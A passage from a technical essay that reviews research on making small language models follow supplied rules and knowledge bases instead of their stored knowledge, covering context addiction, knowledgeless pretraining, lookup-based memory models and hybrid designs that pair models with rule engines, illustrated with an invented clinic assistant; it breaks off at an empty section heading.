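On FaithEval, a benchmark of passages that contradict common knowledge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 version scored 92.8%. ParamMute scored 68.5%, and Canoe, a method that uses reinforcement learning, scored 71.4%. These gaps overstate the advantage, because 241 of the 365 training questions came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues removed those questions from the test, but their model had still been trained on the same kind of passage. On three sets of invented conflicts that it hadn't been trained on, it scored 5 to 9 points higher than ParamMute, which is probably a fairer measure.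 They tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a much smaller one may be worse at choosing what to copy.

Copying is useful in a hybrid system because ordinary software can check a quotation. If the clinic's assistant answers by quoting rule 12, a program can search the rule for the quoted words and withhold the answer if they aren't there. The check won't detect a quotation from the wrong rule, but it will catch a textbook figure that appears nowhere in the supplied text.

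### What the model loses

Training a model to use supplied text can damage its other skills. When *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on tasks that depend on a passage, the model became more faithful to the passage, but its score for following general instructions fell by 37.9%. The score also fell among answers of similar length, so shorter answers didn't explain the drop. The model is old, but a builder should still repeat the format tests after any training of this kind.

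ParamMute can impair a model more severely. With the eight layers fully muted, the model's score on school mathematics problems was 9.9%, compared with 64.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues take the drop as evidence that muting suppresses stored knowledge. But these problems state all the facts the model needs, so muting must also have removed some of its ability to calculate or reason. In a clinic that sets doses by body weight, an assistant built this way could read the rule correctly but miscalculate the dose.

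The loss is reversible because the builder can change λ at run time. The same trained model scored 54.4% on the mathematics problems with λ = 0.5 and 63.7% with λ = 1. Software could therefore lower λ when the assistant looks up a rule and raise it again when the assistant has to calculate. Alternatively, the software could do the arithmetic itself.

### Context addiction

Even without muting, a model that always has helpful text during training may learn less itself. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) uses the term "context addiction" for when a model does well with useful text but badly when the text is missing or misleading.

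They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Every training question came with eight one-sentence documents. Depending on the run, none, four or all eight came from the question's own subject and supported the correct answer, and the rest were about another subject. This kept the prompt length about the same while varying the amount of useful information. At test time, the models received supporting sentences, no sentences, or misleading ones that pointed towards a wrong option without naming it.

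Each cell below gives accuracy in percent after training with 0, 4 and 8 relevant sentences, in that order.

| Model | Supporting text | No text | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.7 → 72.9 → 73.8 | 28.6 → 26.1 → 23.2 | 25.6 → 11.0 → 8.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 68.5 → 81.2 → 79.6 | 40.6 → 39.3 → 37.0 | 32.2 → 22.6 → 17.7 |
| 4 billion | 81.2 → 87.6 → 87.8 | 54.4 → 51.4 → 49.1 | 39.0 → 22.2 → 22.3 |
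| 8 billion | 84.1 → 88.7 → 89.7 | 57.6 → 56.4 → 55.9 | 41.5 → 23.6 → 23.5 |
| 14 billion | 86.3 → 89.8 → 89.8 | 64.7 → 62.3 → 58.4 | 43.0 → 30.2 → 28.5 |

Small models gained the most from supporting text. The 0.6-billion-parameter model improved by 26 points, but the 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 3.5, partly because it had less room to improve. Four relevant sentences provided nearly all of the benefit, so a training set doesn't need perfect retrieval. This is consistent with the advice to clean the data, because some of the text in these mixed examples still supported the answer.

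For the smaller models, the fall in the "no text" column mostly reflects less learning during fine-tuning rather than forgetting. Before any fine-tuning, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 23.4% with no text. Training with irrelevant sentences raised this to 28.6%, since the model had to learn something about the subject to answer. Training with relevant sentences left it at 23.2%, mainly because the helpful text removed the need to learn. Only the 14-billion-parameter model clearly got worse, falling from 63.5% before training to 58.4% after training with eight relevant sentences.

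The change of format could also have caused the fall, because the models had always seen eight sentences in training and now saw none. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by supplying eight irrelevant sentences instead. The models trained with relevant text still scored within half a point of their scores with no text.

The team then looked at which parts of the network the training adjusted. When the training text was relevant, a larger share of the adjustments went to the attention parts and a smaller share to the feed-forward networks, which fits the view that feed-forward networks act as a memory. To test this, they trained three models with eight relevant sentences but adjusted only one part of the network at a time. Adjusting only attention changed accuracy as follows, compared with adjusting only the feed-forward networks.

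| Model | Supporting text | No text | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +4.5 | −1.9 | −5.9 |
| 1.7 billion | +9.0 | −1.9 | −10.0 |
| 4 billion | +2.2 | −2.9 | −12.0 |

To make a small model depend on supplied text, a developer can therefore add trainable weights only to the attention layers. This takes one line of configuration in common fine-tuning software and slightly reduces the compute needed for training.

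Training a model with helpful examples doesn't always make it depend on them. The team also trained tiny models, with up to 7.5 million parameters, on artificial tasks with worked examples in the prompt. On tasks such as flipping the digits of a binary string, more examples in training made the models rely more on the examples and less on the rule itself. On digit arithmetic, dependence stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that models come to depend on the text when using it is easier than learning the rule. If so, a clinic's assistant should readily learn to look up an arbitrary number, but it may keep using its own method for a calculation it already does well.

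### When dependence is the aim

Context addiction is a defect in a general assistant, which has to answer many questions with no document and should notice when a document is wrong. In the clinic's assistant, it is close to what the builder wants. The assistant should decline to answer when there is no rule, so a lower score when no text is supplied does no harm. And when the clinic deliberately departs from the textbook, the model cannot distinguish rule 12 from a misleading document.

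On this reading, the right-hand column of the results by size roughly measures override, and lower figures are better. Training with eight relevant sentences cut the figure by about two-thirds at 0.6 billion parameters and by a third at 14 billion, though the largest model still chose the textbook answer in 28.5% of cases. A clinical rule would probably work better than these sentences because it gives the answer explicitly, while they only imply it.

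Training the model to rely on supplied rules also creates a risk for the clinic. If someone types "50 days" instead of "5 days" into rule 12, the model is more likely to repeat the mistake. It is also more likely to follow a rule that retrieval picked in error. The builder can't train a model to accept every deliberate departure from the textbook and reject every accidental one, because nothing in the text distinguishes them, so people or software have to check the rules before they reach the model.

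Fine-tuning also reduces override much more than it reduces bypass. It lowers m, the rate at which a model keeps its stored answer when the text disagrees, but barely changes K, the share of questions the model can answer without the text. After fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model still answered 58.4% of questions with no text. This is tolerable for the clinic if the assistant follows the new version when a rule changes and has learned to decline when there is no rule.

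This isn't tolerable for a simulated pupil, which should do no better than guessing when its knowledge base is empty. On these questions, most of which have up to ten options, guessing would score not much above 10%, but even the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 23%. ParamMute's margin loss is better suited to this aim because it penalises correct answers that don't depend on the text, and the trained model did assign correct answers a much lower probability when the passage was missing. But muting also removed most of the model's ability to do school mathematics, which a simulated pupil should keep even if it hasn't studied a topic such as photosynthesis.

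## Pretraining a model with fewer facts in its weights

Fine-tuning leaves most of a model's stored knowledge in place, so some researchers change the pretraining text or loss to keep facts out of the weights.

### Replacing names with placeholders

Most of the facts in an encyclopedia are about something with a name. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, therefore hide the names. Their method treats the sentence "Leonardo DiCaprio was born in Los Angeles, California" as follows:

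1. Before pretraining, an entity recogniser (a program that finds names and labels each one by type) marks "Leonardo DiCaprio" as a person and "Los Angeles, California" as a place.
2. Software replaces the names with numbered placeholders, which gives "PERSON442 was born in GPE861". GPE stands for "geopolitical entity", a label that covers countries, states and cities. A name keeps its placeholder throughout a document, but the same number can stand for someone else in the next one.
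3. The model trains on the result. It can learn that people are born in places, but the sentence no longer links DiCaprio to Los Angeles.
4. At run time, software makes the same replacements in the question and the passage. If the question is where PERSON442 was born, the model should answer "GPE861", and software turns that back into the city's name.

Numbers and dates stay as they are, because the team expected the text to make little sense without them.

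To measure the effect, the team trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training text had placeholders. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of models trained on 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news. LAMA tests recall of facts, and SQuAD tests the ability to answer questions about a passage.

| Parameters | LAMA, no text: standard | LAMA, no text: knowledgeless | SQuAD with passage: standard | SQuAD with passage: knowledgeless |
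|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 12.5 | 0.7 | 15.2 | 16.1 |
| 360 million | 20.8 | 1.2 | 20.3 | 22.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 34.7 | 3.9 | 55.9 | 59.8 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 3.8 | 50.5 | 53.9 |

The standard models recalled more as they grew, while the knowledgeless ones stayed below 4% at every size. This bears on the "curse of prior knowledge" because, if larger models don't store more facts, a builder can choose one for its better instruction-following without also getting more bypass, at least on questions about named things.

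If the closed-book questions contained placeholders, recall would have to be low, since nobody could say where PERSON442 was born without a passage. The paper doesn't make clear whether the questions did, but another result suggests that they kept the names. After further training on placeholder text, a normally trained model's closed-book accuracy, averaged over the two datasets, fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. It could hardly have scored 28.5% if the questions had contained no names.

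That result also makes converting an existing model look less promising, because facts already in the weights mostly stay there. Hiding only some of the names from the start works better, but the model still recalls a good deal. Average recall was 20.9% when software replaced half of the names it had found, 9.0% when it replaced three-quarters, and 2.9% when it replaced them all.

### What the knowledgeless models gain from evidence

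The next table covers 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens. In the first two results columns, a keyword search supplied five Wikipedia passages for each question. In the last column, the model could search but did not have to. Each cell gives the standard model's figure followed by the knowledgeless model's.

| Dataset | Score with retrieved passages | Declined to answer (%) | Unsupported answers with search tool (%) |
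|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 → 44.9 | 11 → 19 | 21.5 → 13.2 |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 → 63.4 | 10 → 17 | 18.7 → 11.4 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 79.6 → 84.2 | 13 → 20 | 14.9 → 8.6 |

The knowledgeless model also searched more often, on 56% of Natural Questions items compared with 41%. A hybrid system needs all of these behaviors. However, the model still gave some unsupported answers, because a model can guess even without stored facts. A clinic that used one of these models would still have to check that each answer appears in a rule.

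Some of the gain probably comes from the placeholders themselves. When the answer to a "where" question is a place, the entity recogniser has already labelled the candidates, so the knowledgeless model only has to pick one of the GPE placeholders in the passages. The standard model has to find and copy a name that may be several tokens long.

One comparison supports this suspicion. The team trained another model on text in which software had replaced each name with a random name of the same type. This should also destroy the facts, but the model scored only 38.1 on Natural Questions, much closer to the standard model's 35.7 than to 44.9. However, the replacements may have made the documents incoherent, which could also explain the small gain.

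A test with real names in the questions and passages would help to separate the two explanations. Cohen and colleagues ran one on five tasks. The score fell from 93.8 to 89.6 on FEVER and changed by less than two points on the others. But the answers in all five tasks are labels or options. Nobody has reported how well the knowledgeless models copy a real name from a real passage, which they would have to do if a builder left out the placeholder step.

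The results have other limits. The longest training run used 20 billion tokens, which is too few to produce a model that can answer questions without fine-tuning, so the team fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training examples. The entity recogniser missed an estimated 10 to 13% of names. It also treats "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" as different people, so a model may fail to connect two sentences about the same person.

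### Turning facts into lookups

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues at Cornell University left the names in the text but changed which tokens the model learns to predict. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) calls the result a large memory language model, or LMLM. The conference version, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026), changes "large" to "limited", which describes the weights better.

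Before pretraining, software inserts a database lookup in front of each fact. The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" then contains the date twice, once as the value that the database returns and once as part of the sentence. The training loss leaves out the first copy:

| Part of the training text | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes |
| Marker that opens a lookup | Yes |
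| Query: "Napoleon", "Birth Date" | Yes |
| Marker that requests the value | Yes |
| Returned value: "August 15, 1769" | No |
| Marker that closes the lookup | No |
| "August 15, 1769" in the sentence itself | Yes |

As a formula,

loss = −Σ m_t log p(x_t | all earlier tokens)

where m_t is 0 for tokens in the two "No" rows and 1 for all others.

Failing to predict the first date adds nothing to the loss, so training doesn't push the model to memorise it. When the date appears again, the model can copy it from the earlier text. If it gives the copied date a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01, and memorising Napoleon's birthday could reduce it by at most that much. The same effect occurs in context addiction, where helpful text removes the need to learn, but here it applies from the start of training.

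At run time, the model writes the query and then the marker that requests a value. Software searches the database for the closest entry, inserts its value and lets the model continue. If no entry is similar enough, the software inserts the word "unknown". In a hybrid system, software could detect this failed lookup and withhold the answer.

GPT-4o marked up about the first thousand documents of a 3-billion-token Wikipedia corpus, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on those examples marked up the rest. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts. The team then trained four models with 124 to 382 million parameters. The table gives results for the largest. FactScore is the share of statements in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. T-REx tests whether a model can complete a factual statement, and PopQA consists of questions about obscure people and things.

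| Model | FactScore (%) | T-REx (%) | PopQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| LMLM, 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| LMLM with database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 | not reported |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

With its database, the small model performed close to one 18 times its size, though it had some help making lookups. For the biographies, the team added 5 to the score of the opening marker, which multiplies the odds of starting a lookup by about 148. For T-REx, software forced a lookup at the blank.

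The third row matters most for bypass. Without the database, the model still scored 38.5% on T-REx, about three-quarters of the standard model's score, although Zhao and colleagues conclude from this row that the model retrieves facts instead of memorising them. Some of the answers are easy to guess, such as "actor" in a statement that describes a man as "an Indian" followed by a blank. Even so, the model evidently kept some facts, perhaps because the markup missed them or because they also appear elsewhere in the corpus in a form that nobody would mark. The smallest model's biographies were more accurate without the database than those of its standard counterpart, at 14.9% compared with 10.7%.

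A lookup also doesn't guarantee that the next words come from it. In a sample biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the 176-million-parameter model looked up which club he had joined, received "Kawasaki Frontale", and then wrote "July 30, 2015", which didn't come from the lookup. A program that only counted lookups would have recorded the date as a fact from the database.

### Lookups compared with retrieval

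An alternative is to give an ordinary model passages to read. Zhao and colleagues gave OpenAI's 355-million-parameter GPT-2 four Wikipedia passages per question and compared it with a lookup model of the same design. The lookup model scored higher on FactScore (23.9% vs. 20.1%) and PopQA (52.0% vs. 37.5%), but much lower on T-REx (58.7% vs. 75.8%), whose statements come directly from Wikipedia.

This is a weak test of retrieval, because GPT-2 has no instruction tuning and the team observed that irrelevant passages easily distract models this small. A current small model would be a stronger baseline. A builder can also combine the two methods by giving retrieved passages to a lookup model.

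### Deleting a fact

If a fact is stored only in the database, deleting its entry should make the model forget it. The team tested this with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. They deleted the entries for 5% of the data and compared the model with one that had never trained on those authors. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two (p > 0.05), and the model did as well as before on everything else. A leading method that removes facts by further training reduced the model's general usefulness.

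A p-value above 0.05 means that the test found no difference, but it doesn't show that none exists. Unlike in the pretraining experiments, the team took an ordinary instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it to use lookups. The authors in the test were fictional, so the model's weights held nothing about them beforehand. The result therefore doesn't show that deleting Napoleon's birthday would make that model forget it.

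It does suggest a method a clinic could use without pretraining a model. Fine-tuning an assistant on past questions risks writing the current doses into its weights, where they would compete with next year's doses. If the clinic presents each dose as a value returned by a lookup and excludes it from the training loss, the assistant should learn to look up doses without memorizing them. It would still have the textbook answers from its original pretraining.

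### Facts in free text

The early lookup models stored each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, a format that suits facts like birthdays but few others. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the stored fact be any short piece of text. When the model produces the lookup marker, software takes the list of numbers inside the network at that point and finds the stored item with the most similar list, so the model no longer has to write its query in words.

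Their 360-million-parameter model, trained on 90 billion tokens of web text, scored 36.9% on TriviaQA, compared with 18.6% for its standard counterpart. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions designed to measure stored knowledge, the model scored 21.7%, about level with GPT-4o mini, while its counterpart scored 1.3%. With lookups blocked, the model scored 9.2% on TriviaQA, about half its counterpart's score, so the training again reduced stored knowledge without eliminating it.

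When the model got a PopQA question wrong, it was usually because the search had returned the wrong item. Less often, the model hadn't looked anything up. It rarely misused a fact it had retrieved. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so if a system should always consult its knowledge base, software should trigger the lookup instead of leaving the decision to the model. The tutoring agent worked this way, and it also had trouble with retrieval.

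The new design is harder to maintain. People can read the stored text, but the lists of numbers used to find it work with only one model. Fine-tuning that model to write a new format will shift its internal numbers, which may then no longer match the stored ones. Feldman and colleagues leave this problem unsolved. Both Cornell methods also build their database from the training text, whereas a clinic already has its rules. *KARLA* (2026) addresses the clinic's case by generating training data from an existing knowledge base.

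### Limiting the training text by school grade

The natural limit for a simulated pupil's knowledge is what a child of a certain age has studied. For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 88 billion tokens of web text chosen to match American schooling from kindergarten to Grade 5, when pupils are about 10 or 11. They trained a second model in the same way on unfiltered text.

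The filter first drops any document in which more than 5% of the words are ones people typically learn after age 12. Classifiers trained on examples that a large language model graded then estimate the school level of the remaining documents. (Having the large model grade every document would have cost about $46 million.) Simple rules remove algebraic notation, and a last pass drops documents with terms typical of higher grades.

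The team deliberately made the filter strict. On a set of graded school texts, it rejected everything above Grade 5, but also about 65% of the material it should have kept. On a separate collection, it let through 2.5% of 6,000 more advanced passages, and only three of those it let through contained a clearly too advanced concept.

The resulting model describes gravity as the force that pulls everything down, which is adequate for Grade 5, but it describes Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces". On science questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, its accuracy was much lower for material above Grade 5 than for material at or below that level, while the unfiltered model did about equally well on both. On Grade 8 mathematics, it solved fewer than half as many problems as the unfiltered model, even with 1,024 attempts at each.

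Li, Zeller and colleagues then tried to extend the model's abilities beyond that limit. Increasing its size from 0.6 to 5 billion parameters helped within the elementary grades and a little in Grades 6 and 7, but not in Grade 8. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions, had little effect on advanced problems even when the training set included them. Three worked examples in the prompt made the model's answers shorter, like the examples, but no more accurate above Grade 5. Written explanations made no difference.

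The last two findings suggest that a hybrid system could struggle, because it depends on the model being able to use what the prompt supplies. Both findings concern mathematical methods, though, and a fact is easier to use than a method. The team hasn't yet tested whether the model can answer an advanced question when retrieval supplies the missing fact.

The model also differs from a child in which problems it finds easier. It divides by multi-digit numbers better than by single-digit ones, although pupils learn single-digit division first. A simulated pupil built on this model would have a realistic limit on the topics it has covered, but its mistakes within those topics might not be realistic.

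### A fact with no name in it

The tutoring agent's question about dietary fibre is a good test of all these methods, because "cellulose is a dietary fibre" doesn't mention a person, place or organisation. None of the papers tested such a fact directly, but their designs suggest what would happen.

Placeholders would probably not remove a model's knowledge of a subject like biology. The entity recogniser sometimes hides common nouns (in one of the examples from Cohen and colleagues, it replaced "microwave" with a product placeholder), but not reliably enough to do this. In the clinic's bladder infection example, "three days of antibiotics" would also remain, because the method keeps ordinary nouns and numbers. A knowledgeless assistant might be unable to name the capital of France but still give the textbook's answer instead of rule 12's.

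The first lookup method could store cellulose as an entity and "dietary fibre" as a value. But the examples of entities in the markup instructions are people, organisations, places and works, so the markup would probably miss many facts like this. Free-text lookups should handle these facts better, since any phrase that answers a question can become a stored fact. That makes them the most promising of these methods for a biology tutor, although Feldman and colleagues mainly tested them on the sort of facts in Wikipedia.

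The school-grade filter would probably remove most documents that mention cellulose, along with everything else at that level. It can't remove only one topic. Modeling a pupil who knows Grade 5 science except for one unit would require a new filter and another pretraining run. The original run took 100 hours on eight Nvidia B200 processors.

### How far facts come apart from skills

The evidence for separation comes from tests of general ability. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, a knowledgeless model with 1 billion parameters averaged 65.8 and its standard counterpart averaged 64.4. The 382-million-parameter lookup model averaged 37.8 on a different set of tasks, and its counterpart averaged 37.7. Random guessing would score 30.7 on that second set, and neither model was far above it, so the comparison could reveal little loss of ability.

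The knowledgeless models also did better on common-sense questions, with the 1.7-billion-parameter model rising from 34.6% to 39.6% on CommonsenseQA. The team counts this as evidence that reasoning survives, but it is equally evidence that much knowledge survives, since common sense consists largely of facts about things without names, for example that people nod when they agree.

So facts that attach a value to a name seem fairly easy to remove without losing much else. A model can lose DiCaprio's birthplace and still process the word "born" correctly. Facts about kinds of things are harder to remove because they are partly what the words mean. To use an item stating that cellulose is an indigestible plant carbohydrate, the tutoring agent's model needs the meanings of "indigestible" and "carbohydrate", and text that teaches those words will often mention cellulose. Muting the layers that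 store facts caused a similar problem, removing most of a model's school mathematics.

*LittleLearner* adds a reason to be careful about what to leave out of the weights. In these experiments, a database could supply a missing fact, but the prompt could not supply a missing mathematical method. Removing too much may leave the model unable to use the knowledge base. If the builder removes too little, the model answers from its weights instead of the knowledge base, but testing can measure this bypass and fine-tuning can partly offset it.

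The smallest model, at 0.6 billion parameters, did better on elementary mathematics when trained on narrower, filtered text, but this advantage disappeared at larger sizes. Filtering probably helped because advanced material no longer competed for the model's limited capacity. Competition for capacity is also the explanation given for why small models lose rare formats.

### Whether these models follow instructions

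None of these teams tested the other half of the curse, whether the model can follow rigid instructions. None gave its model a reversed instruction or a strict two-field format. The pretrained lookup models have no instruction tuning, and the team prompted them for biographies by writing the start of the first sentence. Feldman and colleagues leave adaptation to particular tasks for future work. Cohen's team fine-tuned a separate model for each benchmark, and the *LittleLearner* team tested its fine-tuned model on mathematics.

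A model with 176 million parameters, far smaller than those that failed in the tutoring project, wrote long runs of correctly structured lookup queries. It had seen that one structure throughout pretraining, so the result fits the earlier finding that a format needs to be common in the training data. The result doesn't show that a model this small can follow a new format described in the prompt, which is a different skill.

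The models would also be hard to compare fairly with the small models that builders use now. Feldman and colleagues note that the public 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 trained on 11 trillion tokens, 550 times as many as the longest knowledgeless run. Ordinary instruction data is also full of facts, so instruction tuning could put back some of what pretraining left out unless a developer replaced the names or masked the values there too.

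## Dividing decisions between the model and explicit rules

No current training method removes all of a small model's prior knowledge of antibiotics or cellulose. A builder can instead limit how much of each decision the model makes.

A knowledge base gives its owner control only if changing an entry changes the answers it governs. When the model can also answer from its weights, nobody can predict what an edit will do. After the clinic changes rule 12, the assistant may follow the new rule, keep to the textbook's three days, or switch between them depending on how the nurse words the question. The system then fails both design conditions that Moon and colleagues set, which are that the owner can predict the effect of an edit and can correct behaviour through edits alone.

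A trace that cites the rule doesn't restore control. The model generates the citation the same way it generates the rest of its text, so it can put the right rule number next to a figure from its weights instead of the figure in the rule.

A program that applies the rules itself avoids both problems, but Moon and colleagues noted that it handles a narrower range of tasks. For example, it can compare a patient's age with a threshold but can't interpret "Mum turned 62 last week and she looks after Dad".

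Most hybrid systems therefore divide decisions between the model and explicit rules. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) catalogue thirteen ways of joining a language model to a rule engine, drawn mainly from applications of their own engine, FrameX. In all thirteen, the rules call the model and treat its reply as data, which a rule must accept before it counts as a fact. The table lists the main choices from most to least explicit. The last leaves everything to the model, which the catalogue classes as a failure.

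| Design | What the model does | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules decide | Turns text into facts and the verdict into a sentence | The rules |
| Rules check | Proposes an answer or action | The model, within limits set by the rules |
| Rules score | Gives each candidate answer a probability | The model's score and the rules' score combined |
| Rules as text | Reads the rules and answers | The model |

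### The rules decide and the model translates

In an invented example, most clinics offer free flu vaccines from age 65, but this one offers them from 60, and to carers of any age. A patient writes, "I'm 62. Do I have to pay for the flu jab?" In the most explicit design, the system handles the message as follows:

1. The model fills in a form with the service (flu vaccine), the age (62) and whether the patient is a carer (unknown). It copies the words that support each value.
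2. Software checks that the copied words appear in the message and that each value is of a permitted kind.
3. The rule engine compares 62 with 60 and returns "free".
4. The model writes a reply, and software checks that the reply gives the engine's verdict.

The model may have learned that free vaccines start at 65, but the engine produces the verdict. If the clinic raises the minimum age to 63, the engine's verdict for this patient changes to "pay". The check in step 4 can't just search for the word "free", because that would also accept "not free".

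Stored knowledge can still enter in step 1. If the message contains only "I've just retired", the model may fill in 65 as a typical retirement age. Requiring a quotation for every value helps prevent this, but it can be too strict for a small model. When Handschuh and colleagues required exact quotations from an 8-billion-parameter model, the hybrid scored 45%, compared with 60% for the model alone, because the check rejected correct values.

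The model's prior knowledge can also enter through the final reply. To prevent this, the catalogue has the model write only the words around a gap, which software fills with the exact value. A hackathon project used a looser version of this method to write civil protection alerts with an 8-billion-parameter model. The official hazard term and all the facts appeared word for word in 99% of 120 alerts, compared with 45% when the model translated freely.

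A model can be less capable if explicit rules run the process. Handschuh and colleagues tested this on artificial intake interviews with 4 to 96 questions, where rules chose each question and worked out the result. All 770 runs ended in the right decision. A model that applied the same rules from its prompt was right in 39 of 60 runs with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96. In a separate test of single decisions with six local models, a 9-billion-parameter model was good enough when combined with rules, but no model, up to the largest at 70 billion, was good enough alone. The six models came from different families, so 9 billion is only a rough guide to the size needed.

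The explicit design sometimes did worse at first. On simulated telephone triage calls, a model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs and the hybrid in 243. The hybrid's recorded verdicts showed that all its errors came from one fault in the model that judged callers' answers. After the team corrected that fault, the hybrid was right in 278 runs.

### Controlling what the model writes

A rule engine draws valid conclusions from whatever facts it receives. A model that leans towards "must pay" could therefore write that into the form as a fact, and the engine would return it as if a rule had produced it. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that prevents this. The builder lists the facts the model may write and leaves out the conclusion of any rule. The model may write "age 62" but not "must pay", so a verdict can come only from applying a rule.

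This guarantee holds no matter how biased the model is, but the permitted facts can still be wrong. CPUNeSy therefore reads the source twice and withholds the answer if the two readings give different results. On some tasks, another model call checks the facts against the source.

In a test of 240 legal questions that required two to four steps of inference, the best method without a rule engine scored 87.9%. Adding the engine alone raised this to 98.8%. The full procedure scored 97.1% because its gate withheld seven answers to reduce the risk of error; the other 233 were all correct. The gain in accuracy therefore came from the engine. In these runs, only an instruction in the prompt limited the model to the permitted facts. The team tested the enforced version later by adding forbidden conclusions to the recorded output.

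Checking facts against the source had mixed results on a set of contract questions. With DeepSeek as the reader, the check withheld 63 of the 252 wrong answers that had passed the two readings, along with 51 correct ones. With another model, Seed, it withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones.

Two readings by the same model offer little protection against stored knowledge, since the same prior can produce the same mistake twice. For two models whose errors tended to recur, CPUNeSy lowered accuracy on the legal questions by 7.9 points compared with each model's best result without it. The catalogue lists a similar failure pattern, "Self-Judge", in which a model or a close relative of it judges the model's own answer. Software that compares the form with the patient's record would be a more independent check.

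Stored knowledge can also get into the rules. If a model converts the clinic's guideline into code and writes 65 where the guideline has 60, the engine will apply the wrong age every time. The clinic should test the code with patients aged 59, 60 and 64 before using it.

### The model proposes and the rules check

In the next design, the model suggests an answer or action, and the rules accept it or refuse it with a reason. The rules control only what they specify. If the check for the vaccine question requires only that the answer be "free" or "pay", it will accept the model's usual answer of "pay" even when that is wrong. A check that accepts only the correct answer must work out that answer itself, so the model's suggestion is unnecessary.

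The design makes more sense for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as choosing an appointment or planning a series of tests. The rules can forbid tests unsafe for the patient, while the model's stored knowledge influences the choice among the safe ones. The clinic may want this, as long as it doesn't mistake the resulting choices for its own policy.

Handschuh and colleagues have not measured the effect of this design in isolation. They cite planning research in which feedback from a reliable checker raised the share of workable plans from about 12% to 82% in one domain. Their own tests suggest that the wording of the feedback matters. When a model had made a punctuation error in a rule, its first repair succeeded in 5 of 10 runs with the message "expected ';'" and in all 10 with a message that named the correction.

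Two of the catalogue's failure patterns can make a system look more controlled than it is. In a "Decorative Check", software records the result of a check but nothing depends on it. In a "Silent Rule Override", code outside the rules changes a verdict before the rules receive it. One hackathon system recorded "yes" whenever it couldn't reach its judging model, so the rules treated a failed call as approval, and nobody could have seen this from the rules alone.

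### The rules score the model's candidates

Small models often ignore rules in their prompts, so Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, apply the rules to the model's probabilities instead. Their system, NeSyS, predicts what will happen next in a game or on a website. The model gives each candidate outcome i a probability p_i. Each rule is a short Python function that returns a score e_ij for the candidate, usually between −1 and 1, or zero if the rule doesn't apply. Software combines them:

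E_i = Σ_j w_j e_ij

new score_i = p_i × exp(γ E_i)

where w_j is the weight of rule j and γ sets the strength of the rules as a whole. NeSyS picks the candidate with the highest new score. It adjusts γ to the model's preferences:

γ = 1 + (largest log p − smallest log p)

Strong preferences therefore give the rules more weight. A candidate that the rules score at least one point above another always beats it, however low a probability the model assigns the higher-scoring candidate.

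In the vaccine example, suppose the model gives "pay" a probability of 0.9 and "free" 0.1, and the clinic's rule adds one point to "free". Then γ is 1 + log 9, or about 3.2. The new score for "free" is 0.1 × exp(3.2), or about 2.4, which is higher than the 0.9 for "pay". With γ fixed at 1, "free" would score only 0.27, and the model's prior would still determine the answer. The same would happen if the rule's weight were 0.5 instead of 1, even with the adjusted γ.

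The table shows prediction accuracy, in percent, before any fine-tuning. "Rules as text" is an earlier method, WALL-E, which puts rules into the prompt.

| Model and task | Model alone | Rules as text | Rules as scores | Rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion: science game | 32.3 | 38.3 | 48.8 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion: online shop | 22.2 | 22.1 | 80.9 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion: crafting game | 66.4 | 65.8 | 81.0 | 69.2 |
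| Qwen3, 4 billion: science game | 46.9 | 50.8 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion: online shop | 28.9 | 30.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion: crafting game | 67.9 | 65.9 | 81.6 | 76.9 |

Putting rules in the prompt barely helped outside the science game, while the same kind of knowledge helped a great deal when supplied as scores. Difficulty in working out the rules doesn't seem to fully explain this difference. In another comparison, software ran the rules and gave the model their output as text. The 1-billion-parameter model then averaged 49.0% across the three tasks, compared with 82.7% when software added the final rules' scores directly.

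In the online shop task, the rules account for most of the performance, and they did slightly better without the 1-billion-parameter model. γ also had a large effect on this task. After fine-tuning, the same model scored 92.2% with the adjusted γ and 61.3% with γ fixed at 1.

Stored knowledge remains part of every NeSyS decision. When the model also generates the candidates, NeSyS cannot choose an answer that the model never proposed. When no rule applies, E is zero for every candidate and the model's prior determines the answer. If the clinic forgot to enter its rule for carers, NeSyS would answer that a 40-year-old carer must pay. The translating design would return "unknown" if the builder had set the engine to do so when a rule is missing, and this would alert the clinic to the gap.

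### The model reads the rules as text

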